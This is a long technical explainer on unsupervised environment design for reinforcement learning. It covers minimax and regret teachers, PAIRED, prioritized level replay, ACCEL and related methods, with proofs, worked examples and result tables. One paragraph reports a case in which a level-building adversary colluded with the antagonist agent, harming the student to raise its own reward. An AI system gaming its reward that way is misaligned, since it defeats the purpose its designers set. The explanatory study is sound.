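| Robot | No adversary | Random mass and friction | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
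|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

These experiments compare random training with training against adversaries, which the robotics projects in the previous section did not do. Random training was the most robust on two of the three robots, helped by test friction values from the ends of its training range. It did much worse on the half-cheetah, where the student specialized in low friction at the expense of higher friction. With the friction range moved from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, random training was the most robust there too.

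More adversaries didn't always help. On the hopper, performance on the changed robots peaked with three adversaries and then roughly declined, probably because the adversaries split a fixed amount of training. A population can also still produce impossible levels, since each adversary scores highest when the student fails completely. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided this problem by capping every adversary. Dennis and colleagues used an uncapped population of minimax adversaries in the maze, and their students did about as well as those trained on random mazes.

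### The worst fraction instead of the worst level

A compromise between the average and the minimum is to maximize the average return over the worst fraction α of levels, a quantity called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With α = 1 this is domain randomization, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches minimax. *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (2019) used α = 0.1 on simulated robots. Its policies did better in the worst case than policies trained for the average, and better on average than policies trained only for the worst case. CVaR is also used in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), where a network predicts the distribution of future safety costs and the worst tail of that prediction helps decide which conditions a legged robot trains in.

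This reduces the problem of impossible levels but doesn't remove it. Suppose a fifth of all random mazes have no route to the goal. With α = 0.1, the worst tenth may consist entirely of such mazes, so every policy scores 0 and the student learns nothing, as under minimax. With α = 0.3, up to two thirds of the selected mazes can be impossible, and the student learns only from the rest. The developer must therefore choose α well above the share of impossible levels, which is usually unknown. Defining a fraction of levels also requires a probability for each level, and minimax was originally attractive because it didn't need one.

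CVaR works better as a test, provided the impossible levels are removed first. *No Regrets* (2024) runs a trained student for 10 episodes on each of 10,000 random solvable levels and reports its success on the worst few per cent. In a maze, a short search program can check whether a route exists. No such program exists for a robot under random forces, so Lanier and colleagues had to train hundreds of policies.

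### When minimax is the right choice

Minimax and minimax regret differ only if the best achievable return varies from level to level. If it is the same number b on every level, a policy's largest regret is b minus its lowest return, so maximizing the lowest return also minimizes the largest regret. The developer can then use a minimax adversary without estimating the best return on each level.

When the best possible return varies between levels, the choice depends on what a low return means. For example, the best possible return might be 60 on a hard level and 100 on an easy one. Policy C gets 55 on the hard level and 60 on the easy one, while policy D gets 45 and 95. Policy C's lowest return is higher, 55 against 45, but its largest regret is 40 and policy D's is only 15. If any return below 50 means that the robot has fallen on someone, the developer should choose C, however large its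 regret on the easy level. Lanier and colleagues make a similar distinction. They recommend regret for training a broadly capable agent when no tasks matter more than others, and the worst case when performance must hold up under the hardest conditions the agent will face.

Minimax is therefore the right rule when the level space contains only situations that can occur, one policy can reach an acceptable return on all of them, and the harm depends on the return itself rather than on how much better another policy would have done. Safety-critical control can meet these conditions if engineers know the limits of the disturbances.

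Worst-case analysis is even easier to justify when an agent faces a real attacker. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls such analysis overly pessimistic because it assumes the environment opposes the agent, but someone who tampers with an agent's inputs does oppose it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trains agents against such tampering by estimating their worst-case performance from episodes already collected in ordinary training, and its agents had the highest worst-case returns in the benchmarks it used.

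## The case for regret: a teacher and a second agent

Regret separates hard levels from impossible ones, but to use it, a teacher must estimate B(θ), the best return any policy can get on a level. In PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), Dennis and colleagues estimate B(θ) with a second agent that attempts the same levels as the student. If the second agent reaches the goal of a maze, the maze is solvable.

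PAIRED trains three networks together. The protagonist is the student. The antagonist has the same architecture and learns the same task. The adversary is the teacher, which builds the levels. The antagonist and the adversary are both rewarded when the antagonist outscores the student.

Both agents attempt each level several times. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), which applies PAIRED to web pages, writes the estimate for M attempts each as

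Regret ≈ max over i of Rᵢ(antagonist) − (1/M) × [R₁(student) + … + R_M(student)]

Suppose the antagonist's four attempts at a maze earn 0, 0.91, 0.87 and 0, and the student's earn 0, 0, 0.80 and 0. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the student's average, or 0.91 − 0.20 = 0.71. The antagonist's best score is closer to B(θ) than its average would be. In a maze, where only the agents' choices vary, no attempt can beat B(θ), so on average the estimate doesn't exceed the true regret, though it can be far too low if the antagonist is weak. When the environment involves chance, one lucky attempt can make the estimate too high.

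### The training loop

1. Initialize the three networks at random.
2. Let the adversary build a level.
3. Run the student on the level and record its returns.
4. Run the antagonist on the same level and record its returns.
5. Compute the regret estimate.
6. Update the student by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the regret as its reward.
7. Update the antagonist, with the regret as its reward.
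8. Update the adversary, also with the regret as its reward.
9. Go back to step 2 with the updated networks.

Neither agent can affect the other's return, so in steps 6 and 7 each agent learns to raise its own. The other agent's return still adds noise. When Dennis and colleagues trained both agents on the ordinary maze reward instead, the agents learned to solve more complex mazes. For the tests on hand-drawn mazes, the researchers kept regret as the reward but spread the other agent's best return over the whole episode as a small penalty at each step. Subtracting it all at the end would have punished an agent for reaching the goal.

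### Why regret picks the easiest level the student fails

With the maze reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / 250) for a success, consider four mazes:

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Student's return | Regret estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist takes 25 steps, student fails | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Antagonist takes 125 steps, student fails | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antagonist takes 25 steps, student takes 35 | 0.91 | 0.874 | 0.036 |

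A minimax adversary would earn the same score on the first three mazes. The PAIRED adversary scores highest on the easiest maze that the student fails, and it gains nothing from an impossible one. It favors easy mazes because of the bonus for speed. If every success earned 1, the 25-step and 125-step mazes would both have a regret of 1.

The ranking changes as the student improves. If the student solves the 25-step maze in a fraction p of its attempts, and as fast as the antagonist, the regret there is 0.91 × (1 − p). Once p passes about 0.4, this drops below 0.55 and the adversary scores higher with the 125-step maze, provided the antagonist can solve it by then. Difficulty then rises without anyone setting a schedule. Dennis and colleagues compare the result to the "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology for tasks just beyond what a learner can do alone.

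### Success wherever success is possible

Dennis and colleagues proved that minimax regret picks a policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible, under three conditions:

- Every achievable return counts either as a success, between S_min and S_max, or as a failure, between F_min and F_max, and every success beats every failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure, C = S_min − F_max, is larger than the spread within either range.
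- Some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

The proof compares a policy that succeeds on every solvable level with one that fails on a solvable level. On a solvable level, the first policy and the best policy for that level both have returns in the success range, so they differ by less than C. On an unsolvable level, both returns are in the failure range and again differ by less than C. The first policy's largest regret is therefore below C. The second policy has a regret of at least C on the solvable level it fails, so it can't be the minimax regret choice.

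In the earlier example of six policies, only policy A succeeds on all five levels, and it has a regret of 25 on each. Every other policy has a regret of 100 on the one level it fails, so A is the minimax regret policy.

The maze reward doesn't satisfy the second condition. Successful returns range from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, but the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than failure. Giving up on a maze that takes 240 steps produces a regret of 0.136, while wasting 50 steps in an easy maze produces 0.18. A minimax regret policy might therefore give up on a long maze to save time in short ones. A reward of 1 − 0.4 × (steps taken / 250) would meet the condition, since successful returns would then lie between 0.6 and 1.

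The theorem also doesn't cover randomized policies, because their average return can be anywhere between the returns for failure and success. The random mixture of policies B to F described earlier has a regret of 20 on every level, which is lower than A's, even though it sometimes fails.

### What holds at equilibrium

The second theorem of Dennis and colleagues concerns training. If the student, antagonist and adversary are at a Nash equilibrium, and no joint change to the antagonist and adversary would raise the regret while the student's policy stays fixed, then the student's policy is a minimax regret policy. The proof treats the antagonist and adversary as a single player in a zero-sum game against the student, with regret as the payoff, and then applies the standard minimax theorem.

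A Nash equilibrium alone isn't enough, because it only rules out gains from one player changing alone. Suppose the adversary can build mazes with locked doors but doesn't, and the antagonist has never learned to use a key. If the adversary starts to build locked doors, the student and the antagonist both fail and the regret is 0. If the antagonist learns to use keys, it gains nothing, because no maze has a lock. Neither gains unless both change, so the student never meets a lock. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports this kind of failure in key mazes. The antagonist had trained on the same levels as the student, so it was likely to fail wherever the student did. Students trained with PAIRED did extremely badly on hand-designed key mazes.

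Without the joint best response, there is still a weaker guarantee that, at equilibrium, the student does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The student could copy the antagonist, so it can't be behind on the levels the adversary builds. If it were behind on any other level, the adversary would gain by switching to that one. This guarantee is only as strong as the antagonist. If the antagonist can't use keys, for example, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the student can solve levels with locks.

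Neither theorem shows that training reaches equilibrium. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) state this limit for their own extension of the theory in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that PAIRED is unlikely to reach equilibrium. The original proof treats the game as a finite table of payoffs, with one entry for each combination of fixed policies and levels. In practice, each player adjusts the weights of a neural network, and the payoff has many peaks and valleys as those weights vary. The minimax theorem doesn't apply to such a function, and gradient steps by opposing players can cycle without converging.

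Monette and colleagues propose a game that does converge under certain assumptions. Their teacher keeps a probability for each level in a fixed set, instead of using a network to build levels. It gets a bonus for spreading out the probabilities and learns much faster than the student. The paper proves that training reaches a point where neither side can improve by small gradient steps. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, since a larger change might still help. Their practical algorithm relaxes some of the assumptions because meeting them hurt performance. It beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

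### The 2020 maze results

Dennis and colleagues tested their students on mazes that no teacher had built, with five training runs per method and ten trials per run. In a hand-drawn maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED students reached the goal in 40% of trials, minimax students in 10% and students trained on random mazes in none. In another, called Maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. All three methods did well on simpler tests that changed only the number of walls, though minimax students were clearly worse with 50 walls. During training, only PAIRED students kept solving longer and longer paths.

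Each percentage rests on 50 trials from five students, so 18% means nine successes. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because later set-ups reversed it. In *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained students for 250 million steps on mazes with up to 60 walls and tested them on 12 hand-designed mazes, including Labyrinth and Maze. PAIRED's average success rate was 8% lower than domain randomization's. In the standard maze experiments of *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, PAIRED did about as well as domain randomization. The original results show that a regret-seeking teacher can produce useful mazes, but they don't establish that it beats a well-tuned random generator.

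The PAIRED students of 2020 trained for 3 billion steps. Jiang and colleagues surpassed their results well before 250 million steps with a method that replays selected random levels instead of building its own.

### Why the teacher is hard to train

PAIRED's adversary observes the partly built maze, the current step number and random numbers that let it vary its designs. Its only information about the student comes through its reward. When the student masters one kind of maze, the adversary has to update its network's weights in small gradient steps before it builds another kind. Jiang and colleagues call the adversary "inherently slow to adapt".

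The adversary takes 52 actions to build a maze and then receives a single number, the regret, as its reward. A regret of 0.91 doesn't show which of the 50 walls mattered. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) add in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that both agents keep changing, so the same maze can earn 0.91 early in training and almost nothing later. In their maze experiments, the adversary often narrowed its choices to a small set of designs before training ended. With up to 60 walls allowed, its mazes became sparser over time, and the students did poorly on the test mazes.

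An untrained adversary must also build some usable levels by chance, or it has no regret to learn from. Dennis and colleagues suspect that this is why the tile-by-tile version described earlier failed. The rule for repeated placements may have contributed, since placing the agent or the goal again moved it to the new tile. An adversary that picks its four options equally often therefore leaves both in the bottom row about 95% of the time, usually a few tiles apart.

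The adversary can also raise its reward without finding anything the student needs to learn. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case in which the adversary colluded with the antagonist by putting stronger forces on the student and giving the antagonist an easier task. The published hopper experiment rules this out by applying the same torques to both agents. But a shared level can still suit one agent's habits better. In car racing, for example, the adversary settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the student never caught up.

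One response is to let whichever agent does better on a level serve as the antagonist. Dennis and colleagues tried this, and also tried populations of agents. Both versions solved some of the difficult test mazes but did worse than PAIRED with a fixed antagonist. The researchers attribute this to the adversary no longer having a stable partner to coordinate with.

### Keeping the adversary varied and copying the antagonist

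Mediratta and colleagues tested several fixes. The simplest was to give the adversary and both agents an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping action probabilities spread out. The bonus counteracts the narrowing of the adversary's designs.

Their next repair helps a student that has fallen behind. If a level has high regret, the antagonist can solve it, so the student can learn from the antagonist's behaviour. They used a form of behavioural cloning, adding a penalty to the student's training that grows as its action probabilities diverge from the antagonist's. In a two-way version, the antagonist also copies the student.

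Students trained on mazes with a budget of 25 walls and were tested on 12 other mazes, with five runs per method and 100 episodes per run. The table gives their success rates. Robust PLR, the main baseline, trains only on replayed random levels with high estimated regret.

| Method | Labyrinth | Maze | Average of 12 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
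| PAIRED with one-way cloning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| PAIRED with both | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Robust PLR | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The entropy bonus accounted for most of the gain, and cloning helped only in combination with it. With both changes, PAIRED came close to robust PLR but did not beat it on average. The best combination depended on the environment, so a developer with a new environment would have to try them all. In car racing, the entropy bonus with two-way cloning worked best and beat robust PLR by a clear margin, while in mazes with up to 60 walls the entropy bonus alone worked best.

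Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the adversary's network with random edits to existing levels, while still using the two agents to estimate regret. ACCEL, which also edits levels at random but scores them by the student's own prediction errors, did much better on three validation mazes and better on the two-legged walker. The two-agent estimate therefore seems to be a weakness separate from the difficulty of training the adversary.

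The repairs have had mixed results on harder robots. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, with five runs each. On random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, PAIRED had a lower success rate than domain randomization on three of the five robots, including the Go1 (28.9% against 34.9%). Two-way cloning gave the best result of any method on one robot's unfamiliar terrain, 23.2%, but on the Go2 its students succeeded on 0.2% of the random terrain. Random editing with PAIRED's regret estimate was more consistent and beat plain PAIRED on four robots. The study gave every method the same number of student steps but did not count the antagonist's steps, so PAIRED used twice as much simulation.

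### Steering a generator with regret

Chung and colleagues stopped training the level generator by reinforcement learning altogether. They use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in many small steps. Their method, ADD, works as follows:

1. Before the student starts, train the diffusion model on 10 million random mazes. It can then produce the full variety of random mazes.
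2. Train another network, the environment critic, to predict from a maze's layout how the student's returns there will be distributed.
3. Estimate regret as the average of the best few predicted returns minus the average of all of them.
4. While the diffusion model removes noise, nudge each step in the direction that raises this estimate.
5. Train the student on the resulting mazes, update the critic with the student's results, and repeat from step 3.

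ADD is designed to draw each level with a probability proportional to exp(ω × regret), where ω sets how strongly regret counts. With ω = 5, a maze with a regret of 0.9 is about 90 times as likely as one with a regret of 0, but every maze can still be drawn, which addresses the narrowing. When Chung and colleagues mapped the mazes that each method had generated, PAIRED's fell in one small region, while ADD's covered a much larger one.

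ADD students solved 85% of trials on the 12 test mazes, and ACCEL students solved 72%. ADD students also solved 72% when trained for half as many steps, which equalized the number of updates to the student's network. Without the nudges, the diffusion model produced ordinary random mazes, and its students solved 63%. For the two-legged walker, random terrain was too hard at first, and ADD generated easier terrain over time. The other methods' students were still earning returns of 0 or less on their training levels.

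If the student always fails in a maze, every predicted return is 0, so the best few are no higher than the average and the estimated regret is 0. A solvable maze then gets the same estimate as an impossible one, whereas in PAIRED a capable antagonist could tell them apart. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they have no tight bound on the gap between the estimate and the true regret. They also have no proof that training converges.

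### A teacher that reads the student's policy

Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, instead give the teacher information about the student. Before training, their method, SHED, fixes 10 to 15 evaluation levels spread across the level space. The student's scores on those levels represent its policy. The teacher takes these scores as input and outputs the parameters of the next training level, so it can respond to a change in the student without first updating its own weights.

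The teacher's reward is the student's total improvement on the evaluation levels, minus a penalty for uneven improvement. The teacher's training data is slow to collect because each decision the teacher makes requires a whole period of student training. Li and colleagues therefore train a diffusion model to predict how a student's scores will change after a given level, and add these simulated outcomes to this data.

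The SHED experiments gave each student only 50 levels and trained the teacher on 50 students in succession, or about 2,500 levels in all. On a simulated lunar lander, the two-legged walker and a maze task, the resulting students scored higher on unseen levels than students trained with PAIRED, ACCEL or domain randomization. Training on so few levels per student suits SHED, because its teacher has already taught 49 students when it reaches the last one. ACCEL's original experiments updated the student 30,000 times, compared with 1,000 here.

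SHED also avoids PAIRED's main difficulty. Its maze teacher chooses a few general features, such as size and structure, instead of placing walls, and ChatGPT writes a maze to match. Li and colleagues expect the method to lose efficiency when the teacher must set many parameters itself. Because SHED's reward measures progress instead of regret, the guarantee that the student plays minimax regret at equilibrium doesn't apply.

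## Regret without a second agent: replaying and editing levels

Prioritized level replay (PLR) doesn't need PAIRED's second agent, which doubles the simulation, or its network that has to learn to build levels. A random generator makes the levels, PLR scores each one from the student's own results, and the student replays high-scoring levels more often. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, designed the method for environments in which a program builds each level from a number called a seed. The developer doesn't have to control how the program works, as long as the same seed always produces the same level.

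### Which levels to repeat

PLR keeps levels in a store called the buffer and repeats these steps:

1. With a fixed probability, the replay probability, draw a level from the buffer. Otherwise, have the generator make a new one.
2. Let the student play the level and train on the experience.
3. Compute the level's score from that episode, and note when the student played it.
4. If the level is new, add it to the buffer. When the buffer is full, the new level takes the place of the one with the lowest chance of replay, provided the new level's score is higher.

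In step 1, the chance of drawing level i from the buffer is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ × (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

Here rankᵢ is the level's position in the buffer when sorted by score, highest first; c is the number of episodes so far; and Cᵢ is the episode in which the student last played the level. The first term gives more weight to high-scoring levels, and a smaller β concentrates that weight on the top ranks. The second term gives more weight to stale levels, which the student hasn't played for a long time. The constant ρ sets the balance between the two.

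The table shows the result for a buffer of four levels, with β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, the values that later maze experiments used.

| Level | Rank by score | Episodes since last played | Score term alone | Staleness term alone | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 88% | 5% | 63% |
| B | 2 | 20 | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| C | 3 | 30 | 2% | 15% | 6% |
| D | 4 | 140 | 1% | 70% | 22% |

PLR needs the staleness term because a score reflects the student's ability when it last played the level. Level D may have scored low because the student could not make progress on it 140 episodes ago. The student may have learned the necessary skill since then, but only replaying the level can show whether it has. When a score is too high, the student soon replays the level and the score is corrected, but a score that is too low is not corrected this way. In a buffer of 4,000 levels, the score term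 alone would give 99.8% of replays to the top ten levels, while the staleness term alone would ignore the scores.

The first test of PLR used Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with program-generated levels, and 200 training levels per game. Students trained with PLR had a 28% higher average return on unseen levels than students who drew their training levels uniformly, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 games. Combining PLR with a method that alters the student's input images raised the gain to 76%. Replay helped only when ρ was strictly between 0 and 1, so that both terms had some effect.

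In a separate set of mazes with graded difficulty, PLR moved towards harder mazes as training went on, although it had no information about difficulty. A student that replayed 6,000 of these mazes did better on unseen ones than a student that drew freely from all 4 billion or so. In both tests, the unseen levels came from the same generator as the training levels, which is an easier test of robustness than hand-drawn mazes.

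### Scoring a level from the student's own predictions

The usual scores compare the student's results on a level with what its value network predicted. Absolute value loss and positive value loss do so through the generalized advantage estimate, which adds up the temporal-difference errors from step t to the end of the episode and gives later errors less weight:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

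The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. If γ and λ are both 1, the sum is simply the return that the student collected from step t onwards minus the return it had predicted. Over an episode of T steps, the three scores are:

- **Absolute value loss:** the average of |Aₜ| over all steps.
- **Positive value loss:** the average of max(Aₜ, 0) over all steps.
- **Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC):** the average of R_max − V(sₜ) over all steps, where R_max is the highest return the student has ever obtained on that level.

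The original PLR used the absolute value loss. Jiang and colleagues replaced it when they extended PLR in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, because it doesn't generally correspond to regret. It also counts outcomes that are worse than the agent predicted, and they warned that it can favour policies with highly variable results in the long run. The other two scores are attempts to estimate regret.

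Suppose γ and λ are both 1, and a student solves a four-step maze about once in five attempts. In a successful attempt, the student predicts returns of 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, then receives a reward of 0.9. In a failed attempt, it predicts 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and receives no reward.

| Latest attempt | Absolute value loss | Positive value loss | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
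| Failure, after an earlier success | 0.125 | 0 | 0.775 |

If 0.9 is the best possible return in this maze, the student's true regret is about 0.7 whether its latest attempt succeeded or failed. Positive value loss falls to 0 after a failure, so the maze drops to the bottom of the ranking until it is stale enough to be replayed. MaxMC stays high because R_max is still the return from the earlier success.

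If the student has never reached the goal and its value network has learned to predict 0, both scores are 0, whether the goal is walled off or the maze is too hard for now. PLR treats both kinds of maze as useless. It replays the hard maze only after the student has learned the skill in other mazes and then succeeded in the hard one at least once. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel saw this as an advantage, because returns keep changing in levels just within the student's reach and the value predictions lag behind, so high scores should identify the levels it can learn from now.

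Positive value loss compares the student with its own current policy, so a student that reliably takes a poor route scores near 0 despite its regret. MaxMC can detect this regret only if the student has made at least one good attempt at the level. Averaging its score over steps also makes sense only if the reward arrives at the end of the episode, because R_max covers the whole episode while V(sₜ) covers only the rest of it. For dense rewards, Jiang and colleagues used R_max − V(s₀) instead.

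According to *TRACED* (2025), MaxMC also uses an undiscounted return for R_max, while the value network predicts a discounted one. With γ = 0.995, a 100-step maze then gets a MaxMC score of about 0.14 even if the student always takes the shortest route and so has a regret of 0. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimated regret a fundamental challenge for the field and warns that the scores can overemphasize levels where the student does badly by chance and miss informative ones. In other experiments, both scores followed the student's success rate more closely than its regret.

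### Two teachers at once

PLR trains the student partly on replayed levels and partly on new random ones. Jiang and colleagues modelled this as a game with two teachers, which they called dual curriculum design. A generator creates levels, and a curator chooses which existing levels to repeat. In PLR, the generator is random and the curator selects levels with high regret, while PAIRED has only a generator, which is trained to create levels with high regret.

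Let p be the share of training levels that come from the teacher that seeks regret, so that 1 − p is the share of random levels. (One passage of the paper uses p for the random share.) Suppose every policy's expected return on every level lies between B⁻ and B⁺. At a Nash equilibrium of this game, the student's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable one by at most

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

The proof has three steps:

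1. The two teachers don't affect each other, so at equilibrium the regret teacher is already choosing the levels where the student's regret is highest.
2. The student's policy is the best one for the mixture of both teachers' levels. Replacing the mixture with the regret teacher's levels alone changes any policy's average return by at most (B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p).
3. This change can lower the student's average and raise that of a rival policy, so on the regret teacher's levels the student trails the best policy by at most twice that amount. Because these are the levels where its regret is highest, the limit applies to its worst-case regret.

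The paper states the formal inequality in reverse, as a lower bound on the student's regret, but the proof establishes the upper bound.

The limit is useful only if p is well above one half. When returns lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 1, and the limit equals 1 at p = 0.5. It falls to 0.1 at p = 0.95 and to 0 at p = 1.

An example adapted from the paper's appendix shows how random levels can pull a student away from the minimax regret policy. Returns range from 0 to 100, and the level space has two special levels, X and Y, and a very large number of ordinary ones.

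| Policy | Level X | Level Y | Each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 52 | 0 | 26 |
| D | 0 | 52 | 26 |

A student that flips a coin between A and B has an average return of 50 on X and on Y, so its largest regret is 50, which is the smallest achievable. Now suppose half the training levels are random and the regret teacher supplies the other half, split equally between X and Y. Policies A and B average about 25 on this mixture, while C and D average 26. The student therefore learns to flip a coin between C and D, which gains about one point on average but makes it less robust, raising its regret on X and on Y from 50 to 74.

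Jiang and colleagues concluded that the student shouldn't learn from random levels. In robust PLR, the student plays each new level so that it can be scored, but takes no gradient step on that experience. The student therefore trains only on levels chosen by the curator, so p = 1. With a replay probability of 0.5, half of the simulation is used only to find levels.

Like PAIRED's guarantee, this one holds only at equilibrium. It also assumes a curator that maximizes true regret. In practice, the curator works from estimates and can pick only levels that the generator has produced. It also picks some levels from the buffer by staleness, regardless of their scores. These made up 30% of replays in the maze experiments of Jiang and colleagues and 70% in their car-racing experiments.

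Replay-enhanced PAIRED (REPAIRED) uses PAIRED's adversary to generate levels and gives the student and the antagonist a replay buffer each. The two agents attempt the adversary's new levels without learning from them, and train only on levels from their own buffers. Because the adversary and the replay mechanism both favor levels with high regret, in theory the student plays a minimax regret policy at equilibrium.

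### Mazes and Formula One tracks

In the maze experiments, students trained for 250 million steps on mazes with up to 25 walls. Jiang and colleagues then tested them on eight unfamiliar kinds of maze. Each method had ten training runs, and the student from each run made 100 attempts at each maze. The scores below range from 0 to 1, and the standard errors on single mazes are about 0.1.

| Method | Labyrinth | Maze | Average of eight mazes |
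|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Domain randomization | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| REPAIRED | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| PLR | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Robust PLR | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Robust PLR, 500 million steps | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The robust PLR students learned to roughly follow the right-hand wall, which solves any maze whose walls are all connected. Random search with a good filter found harder mazes than PAIRED's trained adversary did, with far fewer gradient steps. A PLR run took about 100 hours on one graphics card, compared with 160 hours for a PAIRED run and 40 for a domain randomization run.

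The evidence that training on less data helps is weaker here than it looks in the table. After 250 million steps, robust PLR's lead over PLR was about as large as the uncertainty. The lead was statistically significant when both methods had made the same number of gradient updates, but robust PLR needed 500 million steps to get there, twice as many as PLR.

The number of walls mattered as much as the teacher. With up to 50 walls, domain randomization and all the replay methods solved almost every test maze after about 500 million steps, and PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues had let PAIRED place 50 walls but gave their random baseline only 25, which may explain part of PAIRED's original lead.

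Car racing gave a clearer result. A level is a closed track that a curve traces through up to 12 control points, and the student sees the track from above as an image. After 5 million training steps, Jiang and colleagues tested the students on copies of 20 Formula One tracks, which are too intricate for 12 control points to describe. Ten runs per method gave these average returns:

| Method | Average return on 20 tracks |
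|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 534 |
| PLR | 408 |
| Domain randomization | 341 |
| REPAIRED | 293 |
| PAIRED | 19 |

Here robust PLR beat PLR by a wide margin with the same amount of simulation and half as many gradient updates. The researchers also tested AttentionAgent, then the best published agent for this game, which had trained for 8.2 billion steps. It averaged 477, although it did better than robust PLR on 10 of the 20 tracks. The researchers had only one trained copy of AttentionAgent.

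As PAIRED's tracks grew simpler, its students ended up unable to drive even the game's ordinary tracks. Adding replay recovered much of the lost performance, but REPAIRED still did worse than plain randomization. The two methods use different generators, so a trained adversary can evidently be a worse source of levels than a random generator, even when a curator filters its levels.

### ACCEL: editing instead of starting afresh

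A curator can only choose among the levels that the generator happens to produce, and random mazes rarely contain long walls. ACCEL, which *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* introduced, builds on the levels it has already found. It starts from a buffer of simple levels, such as empty rooms, and then repeats these steps:

1. Decide at random whether to generate or to replay.
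2. To generate, draw a new level, let the student play it without training, and add it to the buffer if its positive value loss is high enough.
3. To replay, draw a level from the buffer and train the student on it.
4. Make a few random edits to the replayed level.
5. Let the student play the edited copy without training, and add it to the buffer if its score is high enough.

In a maze, an edit adds or removes walls or moves the goal. On the two-legged walker's terrain, an edit raises or lowers one of the eight parameters by a set amount, such as 0.2 for stump height. The student trains only on levels from the buffer, so ACCEL has the same guarantee at equilibrium as robust PLR.

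ACCEL assumes that regret varies smoothly, so that a small edit to a high-regret level usually gives another high-regret level. Where this holds, ACCEL can build up structure over many edits, such as a ten-tile wall, provided each intermediate maze scores well enough to stay in the buffer. Some of the highest-scoring mazes after 10,000 updates had gone through as many as 40 edits.

Regret isn't always smooth. One extra wall can close the only route to the goal, and regret then falls from its highest value to 0. Step 5 limits the harm because such a maze scores low and stays out of the buffer, so the failed edit uses simulation time but no training time. Features that are useless until complete are a harder case for the smoothness assumption. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* gives the example of a maze with a key and a locked door. As long as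 there is a way round the door, the student can treat it as a wall and ignore the key. The maze becomes much harder only when the door blocks the last free route, so the earlier edits don't raise the score.

After 20,000 updates, with five runs per method, ACCEL students solved 12 standard test mazes in 90% of attempts, against 71% for robust PLR and 62% for domain randomization. The same students, trained only on 15 × 15 grids, were then tested on random mazes of 51 × 51 tiles with a limit of more than 5,000 steps. ACCEL students succeeded in 53% of attempts and PLR students in 25%, while all the other methods failed. The successful students followed the left-hand wall, which explains how they could solve mazes so much larger than those they trained on. On mazes of 101 × 101 tiles, ACCEL students succeeded in 8% of attempts, against 4% for both PLR and domain randomization.

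### The walker and the comparison with POET

Much of the two-legged walker's terrain is so hard that students may learn to stand still, as agents did on POET's difficult courses, even though the walker's dense reward ought to suit random levels. After 30,000 updates with all eight terrain parameters, ACCEL students had an average return of 203 over six kinds of test terrain, compared with 103 for PLR, 61 for domain randomization and −3 for PAIRED.

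POET evolves courses and agents together and discards courses whose scores fall outside a fixed band. To compare ACCEL with POET, the researchers trained new students on POET's five-parameter terrain for 50,000 updates. They called a course extremely challenging if its stumps, gaps and roughness all exceeded the limits POET's creators had set. The baselines were PLR and ALP-GMM, which samples terrain most often where the student's return is changing fastest. The table gives the share of attempts students completed, averaged over ten runs.

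| Test terrain | ACCEL | PLR | ALP-GMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 44% | 4% | 7% |
| Gaps | 61% | 20% | 58% |
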